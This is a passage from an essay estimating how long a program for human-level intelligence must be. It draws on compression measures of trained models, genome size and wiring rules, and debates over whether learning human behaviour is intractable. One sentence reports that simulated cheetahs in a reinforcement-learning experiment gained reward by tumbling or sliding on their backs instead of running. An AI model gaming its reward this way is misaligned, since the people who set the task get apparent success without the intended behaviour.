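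The 4,100 bits do not include the pictures or the training program, which the receiver already has. Sending a program as long as microgpt would add 72,000 bits. The total would still be well under 199,000, but most of it would be the program. With a language model, the receiver has none of the data in advance, so the sender has to encode all of the text.

Much of the message's length comes from choices that even a perfect model cannot predict, such as exactly which word an author will use. To estimate the length of the model alone, researchers subtract the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the difference as the area under the loss curve above its final level. If five successive tokens take 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits during training, and the final model would need 2 bits for each, the estimate is 14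 − 10 = 4 bits.

Blier and Ollivier gave only an informal argument for this subtraction. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. On average, the difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code designed for the weights this training procedure tends to produce. Large language models usually don't fit their text that closely, so the proof does not cover them.

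Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid the subtraction by using two models. A teacher model trains on real text. A student model generates candidate passages, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce, and the teacher selects one for the student to train on. The message only needs to contain the teacher's choice. If the two models make similar predictions, almost any candidate will do, and encoding the choice takes very few bits. For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the student can be described in around 1 bit per weight. At that rate, nanochat's weights would shrink from 9 × 10^9 bits to about 6 × 10^8, which is less than Turing's estimate.

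Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so the number of weights can be a misleading guide to how much a model has learned, even when comparing models. The method has two limitations. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher, and Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the messages without sending them, because choosing the candidates would take far too long.

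### Structure that computation creates

All these short descriptions have the drawback that the receiver has to repeat the training. AlphaZero is an extreme case. It learned without any human games, so its program, the rules of the game and a seed are enough to reproduce its weights. By the usual definition of information, a trained AlphaZero contains little more than that short text, although its weights take up megabytes and it plays better than any person.

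Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the definition misses something because it allows unlimited computing time. They propose a measure for observers whose time is limited. Take every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within T steps, and find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with T steps can find in it. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because the best program just assigns equal probability to heads and tails. The output of a good cryptographic random number generator also has almost none for an observer without the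 time to crack it, even though a short program generates it.

An experiment with cellular automata shows how computation can create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a rule determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so it takes just 8 bits to say which one is in use. Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

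- With rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models soon predicted the result and had little to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them.
- With rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, they kept improving slowly and picked up a lot of structure.

The rule that generated the data was equally short in all three cases. The models trained on rule 54 mostly learned shortcuts for predicting the outcome without calculating every step. With a large enough computing budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better than one that predicted the last row directly, and its estimated length fell sharply. It had probably learned the short rule itself.

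Intelligence may likewise have a short description that takes very long to run and a much longer one that runs quickly. A training program with its data is the short kind, and the weights it produces are the long kind, which someone needs to get an answer within seconds.

Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they prove is only as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. Their estimates for natural data grow much faster, but these depend on how well the researchers trained their networks, since nobody can search through all programs for the best one.

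### Nielsen's thousand lines

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), the physicist Michael Nielsen guessed that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, in Python or a similar language, that matches or exceeds human thinking. He leaned towards the view that intelligence rests on simple principles, partly because of a calculation based on the human genome, but expected that it would take many of them. He still recommended that researchers act as if a very simple algorithm existed, because optimists try more things.

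If the thousand lines have to include the knowledge too, his guess has held. Nobody has written a program that short that behaves intelligently without data or trained weights, and Cyc's 30 million assertions were not enough even for reading.

If the thousand lines need only contain the learning procedure, the guess looks much weaker. Karpathy says of his 200-line microgpt that "everything else is just efficiency", and that none of the changes between it and a commercial model alters the core algorithm. On this view, we already have the short program that Nielsen doubted was possible, and it needs only more data and a faster computer.

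microgpt is far too slow to train a large model in practice. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which means microgpt performs roughly 3 million operations a second on Karpathy's laptop. At that speed, training a model the size of nanochat on 11 billion tokens would take about 400,000 years, and training the commercial model in the table would take about 300 billion. The programs that finish in hours or months are longer and rely on large libraries. Nielsen didn't say whether libraries count toward a program's length. If they do, no program of up to a thousand lines that anyone has run has produced human-level performance in any broad range of tasks.

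Nielsen also doubted that anyone would find a "really easily-described neural network" capable of intelligence. This guess was less accurate, and is right only if the description has to include the weights. The transformer layout takes about forty lines of code in microgpt, and commercial models use wider and deeper versions of it with a few modifications.

### Specification by example

One could object that people did write out the behaviour, by producing the training text. Trillions of tokens include examples of people explaining, arguing, translating and apologising in a wide variety of situations. Karpathy remarks that a conversation with a chatbot is, for the model, just a "funny looking" document to complete. The training program could then be short only because far more people, writing on the Web, had already done what Lenat's team attempted.

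This is largely true. The training text is by far the largest item in the table that comes from people, and without it the same program would produce nothing like a conversation. But the people who wrote the text did not have to state any rules, unlike Lenat's writers, who had to work out why a reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse. People can leave examples of a skill they can't explain, and training language models on those examples got around the problem that Polanyi described.

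Examples alone do not strictly specify a program either, because they do not determine what it should do in a new situation. Infinitely many programs fit any finite collection of text, including one that prints the collection and then nonsense. A learning procedure therefore needs an inductive bias, which favours some of these programs over others. The text and the procedure together determine the model's behaviour.

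A model can also learn to do things that the process behind its data never did. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out who did it from the clues, but the writer may have picked the murderer first and then invented the clues.

One experiment tested the idea with sequences of eight symbols. A random table gave the probability of each symbol following each other one, and the models saw part of this table before the sequence. To predict as well as possible, they had to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence as they read it. The models learned to do both, although the program that generated the sequences had the full table and never estimated anything. Matching the statistics of human writing may therefore require abilities that the writers did not use,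 but the experiment does not show which abilities a model learns from real text.

Self-play systems are the clearest exception to the objection. The rules of chess gave AlphaZero an exact test of its play, and it needed no examples of good play. Most of what people do with language has no such test, though some tasks are easier to grade than others. Language models therefore get much of their behaviour from examples and refine it on graded tasks.

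### What the short script leaves out

A second objection is that 200 lines, or even 8,000, give a false impression of how people build capable models. Karpathy himself lists what commercial developers add. They remove duplicates and poor material from the training text and decide how much should come from each field. They first run many smaller experiments to find good settings, then spread the calculations over thousands of chips for months, at reduced numerical precision. A mistake in these details can waste millions of dollars of computing.

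Some of this work only makes training faster, but the choice of data also affects what the model learns, and even the arrangement of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and one with the final position first. The second was harder to predict, because the model had to infer how the game had reached that position. After further training, the models trained on this format were much better at judging which side was ahead.

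The part that people write for a commercial model is larger than microgpt, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. It would have to be far longer than a million lines to match the weights, since a million lines of 40 characters each would be 3.2 × 10^8 bits, about a 25,000th of the weights in the table. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that the procedure was easy to find, since each line may be the result of years of failed alternatives.

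### Whether thinking has a fixed structure

The division into a written procedure and learned weights suggests that people supply the structure of thought and training supplies the content. Some critics doubt that thinking has a structure of this kind. They imagine a machine that starts with axioms and derives further statements by a simple rule. Its structure is fixed, only its list of known statements grows, and anyone can understand how it works. But it would need more computing power than a galaxy could supply to reach any interesting theorem. A machine that reached such theorems with less computing power would have to develop its own concepts and methods. Its makers might understand the original program but not these concepts and methods, just as someone could know the laws of physics without understanding living things.

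This argument seems right about understanding, but it does not show that the starting program has to be long. Reading microgpt's 200 lines shows how the weights change, but not what they will end up representing. Legg's theorem lends the argument some support, since it implies that no short training program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. The trained model can be far more complex than the training program, because it also draws on the data.

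Training can also produce, inside the model, a second learning procedure that no programmer wrote. In the experiment with the eight symbols, the trained models used such a procedure to estimate missing probabilities while they read, without any change to their weights.

Researchers have also used machines to design the outer procedure, the rule that adjusts the weights. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They replaced the usual hand-written rule with a neural network that takes an agent's experience as input and outputs how the agent should change. Many agents used this rule to learn Atari video games, and another training program then adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed all existing hand-designed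 rules on the Atari games, and several leading ones on tasks not used to discover it.

People still wrote the outer program, chose the games and made reward the objective. But the learning rule was now a set of weights, so a programmer could no longer read it as a few lines of code.

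## What the genome and the brain suggest about the length of the program

Children inherit a genome that, in ordinary surroundings, gives rise to a brain that can learn French or chess, though they inherit neither skill. The length of the genome therefore puts a rough upper limit on the length of the inborn part of human intelligence, the learning procedure, which is the counterpart of microgpt's 200 lines.

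### The size of the genome

DNA is written in four chemical letters, so each position (a base pair) takes two bits to record. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) presented the first end-to-end human sequence. It has about 3.06 billion base pairs, or 6.1 × 10^9 bits, which is about 760 megabytes. That is six times Turing's estimate for a machine that plays the imitation game well, and about two thirds the size of nanochat's weights.

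The limit is loose. According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, 53.9 percent of the sequence is repetitive. Without the repeats, about 2.8 × 10^9 bits would remain, and many of those concern parts of the body other than the brain, such as the liver and skin. A longer genome also doesn't imply a more intelligent animal. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours.

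In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen tries to isolate what is distinctively human, starting from the roughly 125 million base pairs at which human and chimpanzee DNA differ. These come to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this difference affects the brain, so he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so a book with that much information would have 25 million words, about 30 times as many as the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks no single person may ever understand all of it, but a group of specialists perhaps could.

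Describing the brain's wiring would take far more information than the genome can hold. Nielsen counts 100 trillion connections and allows ten numbers to describe each, which takes about 7 × 10^16 bits, over 500 million times his figure for the genes. Zador gets a lower total by recording only which neuron each connection leads to. Picking one of 10^11 neurons takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so all the connections take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The whole genome is still about 600,000 times too short to list them.

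Some animals' genomes do have room for a complete wiring diagram. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect to which takes 302 × 302 bits, or about 9 × 10^4. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put the capacity of the worm's genome at 2 × 10^8 bits in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, enough for more than two thousand such tables. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's.

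| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Nielsen's estimate of the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| Turing's estimate for the imitation game | 1 × 10^9 |
| Human genome | 6 × 10^9 |
| Weights of nanochat | 9 × 10^9 |
| Weights of a commercial language model | 8 × 10^12 |
| Zador's list of the brain's connections | 4 × 10^15 |
| Nielsen's description of the connections | 7 × 10^16 |

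Geneticists have since revised the comparison with chimpanzees. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, from 2025, reports that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species. Nielsen's method would then give 4 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^8 bits, three to seven times his figure. But much of the mismatch lies in repetitive or rearranged stretches, for which two bits per base pair is far too many. A copied stretch can be described in less than a hundred bits by giving where the original starts and ends and where the copy goes.

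A more serious problem is that Nielsen's 125 million bits describe only how to turn a chimpanzee's genome into a human one. Chimpanzees can already see, remember and learn, and a programmer starting from nothing would have to program those abilities too. Nielsen guesses that the key to intelligence doesn't lie mostly in what the two species share, but he grants that it may, so the whole genome is a safer upper limit on the program's length.

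### Whether the genome is a program for a brain

In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from the genome that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. He started with the genome's 800 million bytes, reduced them to 50 million by removing redundancy, and assigned half of those to the brain. That left 25 million bytes, or a million lines of 25 characters. The reduction to 50 million is doubtful, because removing all the repeats still leaves about 350 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure is right only if most of the remaining DNA is also redundant or does nothing. In an earlier essay for Edge, *One Half an Argument*, he had estimated that the entire genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information.

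The biologist PZ Myers attacked the premise instead, writing in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is "not the program; it's the data". He said the program is the organism's development, in which a few hundred billion cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein with only 184 amino acids, which he estimated would get about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's simulation. RHEB helps regulate cell growth by acting on other proteins. Biologists learned this by experiment, because nobody could calculate it from the sequence.

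Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome and only wanted to refute the idea that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is very repetitive. The cerebellum, for example, contains about ten billion copies of a module made of four types of neuron. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the information in a seed doesn't limit how complex a process can become if it keeps adding information. He argued that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

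The length of a description includes both program and data, so calling the genome one or the other doesn't change the length. The length does depend on how much information comes from outside the genome.

Much of development, such as protein folding, follows from the laws of physics and chemistry. Those laws would add little to the length of a program that simulates a growing embryo, though they would add enormously to its running time. The simulation would also have to start with a description of the egg cell, since DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. Nobody has a good estimate of that description's length, but the mother's genes produced much of the egg's machinery, so a large part of the description would repeat information already in the genome.

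Chance adds a great deal of detail to each brain. Myers noted that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome does not specify these differences. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) treats a genome as specifying a range of possible wirings. Recording one person's exact wiring would take a huge number of bits, but a program that only has to produce a working brain can use random numbers for the details left to chance.

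Experience is harder to replace. No law of physics or random number will supply the vocabulary of English or the faces of a child's relatives. Myers's comparison with the chip is correct here, because the genome does not limit how much an adult can know, just as the 8,000 lines of nanochat do not limit how much text its developers can train it on. The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society, suggested in a commentary that Kurzweil meant only the brain's design and not the memories in it, but objected that even the design depends on interaction with the environment. For example, when researchers sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first months of life, the kitten saw very badly with that eye after it was reopened. But almost any ordinary scenery seems to be enough for normal sight, so this dependence does not require a long list of particular experiences.

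Myers's objection therefore refutes any claim that the genome limits the description length of an adult mind. It is a much weaker objection to the same claim about a newborn's mind, provided that one adds a cell to read the genome and an ordinary childhood. If Kurzweil's figure of a million lines is right, those lines would describe a mind that still has to develop into an adult one.

Myers also said that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain from such a short text. That objection concerns the program's running time, not its length. A faster program would have to replace the simulated chemistry with shortcuts, as AlphaFold does for protein folding, and those shortcuts could be much longer than the genome.

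*The Genomic Code* (2024) proposes a different comparison, in which the genome is a generative model of the organism. An image generator's trained weights contain no pictures, but a computer can use them to produce endless pictures of a certain kind. On this view, development similarly turns a compact genome into one of many possible organisms.

### Wiring rules

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck". The genome is too short to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for making them. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, though a brain wired this way would have very limited abilities.

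The actual rules have to be much better than that, because many animals are competent almost from birth. A colt can walk within hours, and young spiders are ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. He concedes that humans are an outlier, since they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

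He also concluded that a machine could match human abilities only if its structure resembled a brain's. In 2019, he wrote that neural networks were still nowhere near a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since overtaken four-year-olds in conversation and mathematics, and their makers did not need the wiring rules of the cortex to build them. His argument about what the genome must contain doesn't depend on his conclusion about machines.

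Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a short set of wiring rules can encode a working skill. They used two neural networks. The large one performed the task, and each of its neurons had a binary label identifying it. The small one served as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them, so running it for every pair generated all the weights of the large network. In one version for recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, a 322-fold compression.

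The researchers trained the two in alternation. They let the large network practise on 10,000 pictures, then adjusted the small network until it reproduced the resulting weights as closely as it could. Its output became the new starting point for the large network, and they repeated the cycle 500 times. Finally, they generated a fresh large network and tested it before it had practised at all:

| Task | Compression | Correct before any practice | Correct after ordinary training |
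|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 percent | 98 percent |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79 percent | 98 percent |
| Small photos in ten categories | 92-fold | 76 percent | 89 percent |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the digit network's accuracy fell to the 10 percent expected from guessing, so its skill depended on which neurons the connections joined. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah that had to learn to run did almost as well at the start as after full training, but only at 4.9-fold compression.

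At 32 bits per number, the small digit network takes up about 63,000 bits. That is about fifteen times the 4,100 bits that prequential coding needed for the labels of the same digits, but the stored network can recognise digits without repeating the training. A newborn spider similarly needs its hunting skills to be ready for use.

Compression sometimes improved what the networks learned. Without it, the cheetah often learned to collect its reward by tumbling or sliding on its back. The compressed cheetahs ran normally, and adapted much faster than uncompressed ones when the researchers increased gravity by half. A network compressed on photos also gave as good a start on pictures of house numbers as the full set of weights, with 92 times fewer values to pass on. But a network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

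The experiment is better evidence about spiders than about children, because Shuvaev and colleagues compressed finished skills, whereas a human genome must above all provide the ability to learn. In the photo task, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then learned no faster than the others. Training was also easier than evolution, because each round of practice directly updated the artificial genome, but animals cannot pass on what they have learned in this way. The compression ratios were also modest. The researchers' press release, republished by SciTechDaily, gives the human genome's compression as 400,000-fold, which is more than a hundred times what they achieved in BeamRider.

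### One procedure or many

A short genome could contain one learning procedure that the brain uses for everything, or many specialised ones. The best-known evidence for a single procedure comes from ferrets. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) describe operating on newborn animals so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed with visual signals as its input.

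Cells in a normal visual cortex respond to edges with a particular tilt, and neighbouring cells usually prefer similar tilts, so they form an orderly map. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex became just as selective for tilt, but their map was cruder. It had about a quarter as many "pinwheel" points, around which the preferred tilts are arranged (1.1 per square millimetre, against 4.5). These figures come from four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. According to MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, a companion study found that rewired animals reacted to the signals as something seen rather than heard. Sur nevertheless stressed that the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

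Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but draw a narrower conclusion. The ferrets could detect light and tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but nobody showed that they used the new map of tilts to do anything. Visual and auditory cortex have similar circuits, so both may apply the same generic operations to whatever signals arrive. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, would have learned to see.

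If all of an infant's cortex used one general procedure, healthy areas should be able to take over from damaged ones. Makin and Krakauer report that children who have a stroke around birth are often left with lifelong disabilities. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually dominates in language, but the matching areas on the right take over, and those contribute to language in healthy people too. The ferret experiment is therefore good evidence that the sensory areas share a procedure, but weak evidence that the whole brain uses one.

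Salamon and colleagues reason that if intelligence follows from a few principles, evolution could increase it by adding copies of existing brain structures, as engineers add circuits to a parallel computer. If it consists of special tricks, each improvement requires a new trick. They cite studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. These correlations favour the first possibility only slightly, because a larger brain may have room for more special tricks, and because size accounts for only a small part of the differences in ability among people.

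Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, show how adding copies can work in a very simple case. Their network reads a string of bits and is trained to output whether the last two contain an odd number of 1s, then the last three, and so on up to the last forty. Each time it reaches 98 percent accuracy, it gets another copy of the same module. The connections between modules cannot be exact copies, so a small network, again acting as a genome, generates them. The number of values to train stays almost constant as the task gets harder, whereas direct training adds a new set of connections for each module. When the modules are small, the generated networks also withstand random damage to these connections better than directly trained ones.

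Salamon and colleagues also point out that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. This suggests that it evolves fairly easily, at least in animals that already have a nervous system. But crows, parrots, elephants and primates all inherited the basic vertebrate brain, so only octopuses and their relatives are a really independent case. Complex learning could also be easy to evolve because many different combinations of abilities produce it. Salamon and colleagues suspect that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking skill, and that people use old abilities to imitate missing ones, for example by picturing abstract ideas. That would explain why people find their way around easily but struggle to do long sums in their heads.

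Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, came to believe that intelligence has no single principle. In a book from the 1980s, he described the mind as a large society of simple, very different processes, and wrote, "The trick is that there is no trick." He later pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions with different architectures, many involved in different mental activities. Nielsen replies that one set of principles could still have produced all these regions, just as gravity alone explains the motions of comets, planets and stars.

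Evidence from artificial networks supports Nielsen's reply. AlphaZero's single learning procedure produced separate specialist networks for chess, Go and shogi, so specialised regions in an adult brain do not prove that the genome contains a separate procedure for each. Specialisation that appears before the relevant experience is stronger evidence for Minsky. Zador mentions that monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces when they first saw them. Adults who lose a particular area of the cortex have permanent difficulty with faces. But each individual still has to learn which face belongs to whom, and Zador thinks that inborn circuits provide only a scaffolding for this.

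Human universals, behaviours found in every culture, are weaker evidence. Nielsen's examples include music and dance, the taboo on mother-son incest, swear words, pronouns and verbs. Some of these may be inborn, but people everywhere also face similar problems. Any group that talks about who did what to whom will find verbs and pronouns useful, even if its members learn language by a completely general method.

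Research on how the cortex develops suggests something between the two extremes. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Genetically controlled substances then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the finer structures within them. This fits a common circuit with inborn adjustments for each region. Zador also describes the cortex this way, although he expects the adjustments to be minor.

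We cannot tell from the length of the genome how large those adjustments are, because hundreds of specialised procedures would fit into it. If Kurzweil's 25 million bytes were divided equally among 500 regions, each would have 50,000 bytes, or about 2,000 lines of code. If the whole genome were divided this way, each would have about 1.5 million bytes.

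## Whether finding the program is computationally intractable

A short program can still be very hard to find. The size of the human genome suggests that a learning procedure for a mind fits into about 6 × 10^9 bits, but there are about 2^(6 × 10^9) bit strings of that length, and nearly all of them are useless as programs. Some researchers argue that finding a suitable one is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If they are right, a program for human-level intelligence could exist even if nobody could produce it.

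### Easy to check, hard to solve

In a polynomial running time such as n³, the exponent stays the same however large the problem size n becomes. Other running times soon become much longer:

| Size n | n³ steps | n^(log₂ n) steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10^6 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 8 × 10^29 | 10^301 |

A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would take about 25,000 years to complete 8 × 10^29 steps. It could not feasibly complete 10^301.

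Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2^n possible assignments. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

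A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring territories share a colour. Nobody has found a polynomial method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but they have not proved it. They call this question P versus NP, where P is the set of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

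### The Ingenia theorem

The best-known argument that human-like AI is intractable comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they do not doubt that a suitable program exists, but they argue that engineers cannot obtain it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

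They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of bits, and n is the maximum length of a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a person might display in situation s. In the problem they call AI-by-Learning, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

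Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The engineer's method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in n, such as 1/n².

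This is a very low standard. Suppose that situations are n = 100 bits long, that 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, and that δ and ε are both 1/n². Random guessing is right 1 percent of the time. The engineer needs a program that is right 1.01 percent of the time, and her method for finding one may fail in 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues make her task easier in other ways. Her examples are an unbiased sample without errors, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A good enough program is guaranteed to exist and may itself run quickly, so all the difficulty lies in finding it. Real engineers work under worse conditions, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the real problem as at least as hard as hers.

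The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that each pair a string of n bits with one further bit, and the task is to determine which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts the further bit correctly, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is one half, the best program in the second case is right at most 50.1 percent of the time for strings of 100 bits, and its advantage is below 10^−30 for strings of 10,000 bits. A theorem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that the problem is intractable.

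Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the further bits as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have returned at least one program that clearly beats a coin. If no program can beat a coin, M cannot have returned one.
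5. The test result therefore reveals which case applies, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist.

They call the result the Ingenia theorem. It depends on an unproved assumption, because Hirahara's result is a proof of NP-hardness. Since the procedure above also uses random samples, the theorem needs an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that even programs using random numbers cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy lists both assumptions in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a survey of such arguments, and notes that they are widely believed.

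Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but differs greatly from people in careful ones. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a quick way to make and combine the pieces would be a quick way to make the whole.

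In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* as a warning to psychologists who use language models instead of human participants. They wrote that the Sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI, though they accepted that a system may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks". The article's press release from Radboud University, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI can never be trained to reach human-level cognition. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which describes how the work grows as situations become more complex but sets no minimum for situations of any particular size.

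### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof does not depend on anything specific to human behaviour. In step 2, the method M receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. But Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour. It could work perfectly there and still fail on the artificial examples, in which case the test in step 3 would be uninformative.

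He illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" leaves every step of the proof unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. With the same substitution, the proof would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

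The proof does show that, under the usual assumptions, no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have had such results since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody expects a learner to predict the output from examples. Human behaviour has much more structure. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that a network can exploit if its inductive bias suits them.

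A similar mistake appears in arguments based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, answers that intelligence only has to work in a world with regularities. People can function on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because they can still use past experience to predict what will happen there.

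The theorem's examples are not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate them, but Guerzhoy argues that this condition still admits countless patterns that no human would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's problem easier by giving her perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on patterns that have nothing to do with people. Their result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

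The theorem also applies poorly to a single target. NP-hardness describes methods that must handle infinitely many different problems, whereas Dr. Ingenia has only one. The idealised conditions guarantee that a suitable program for human behaviour exists, so a "method" that ignores all data and prints that program would solve her problem immediately. Nobody knows which method this is, but because it exists, the human case by itself cannot be intractable in the technical sense. Dr. Ingenia's real difficulty would need some other measure, such as how many designs she would have to try.

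Guerzhoy says that anyone trying to repair the proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, perhaps by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. But learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and the problem may become artificial if they don't. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is easy.

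This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about AI. Guerzhoy's 2026 survey lists his reply as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original article. Van Rooij and Guest's restatement relies on the theorem without discussing the objection.

### Worst cases and growth

Even a sound proof of NP-hardness would leave open how long finding the program takes in practice, because NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. A computer can solve a 3-SAT problem in polynomial time if every condition mentions only two variables, and Guerzhoy compares human behaviour to such a special case. Delivery companies also plan good routes through hundreds of stops, although finding the best route is NP-hard.

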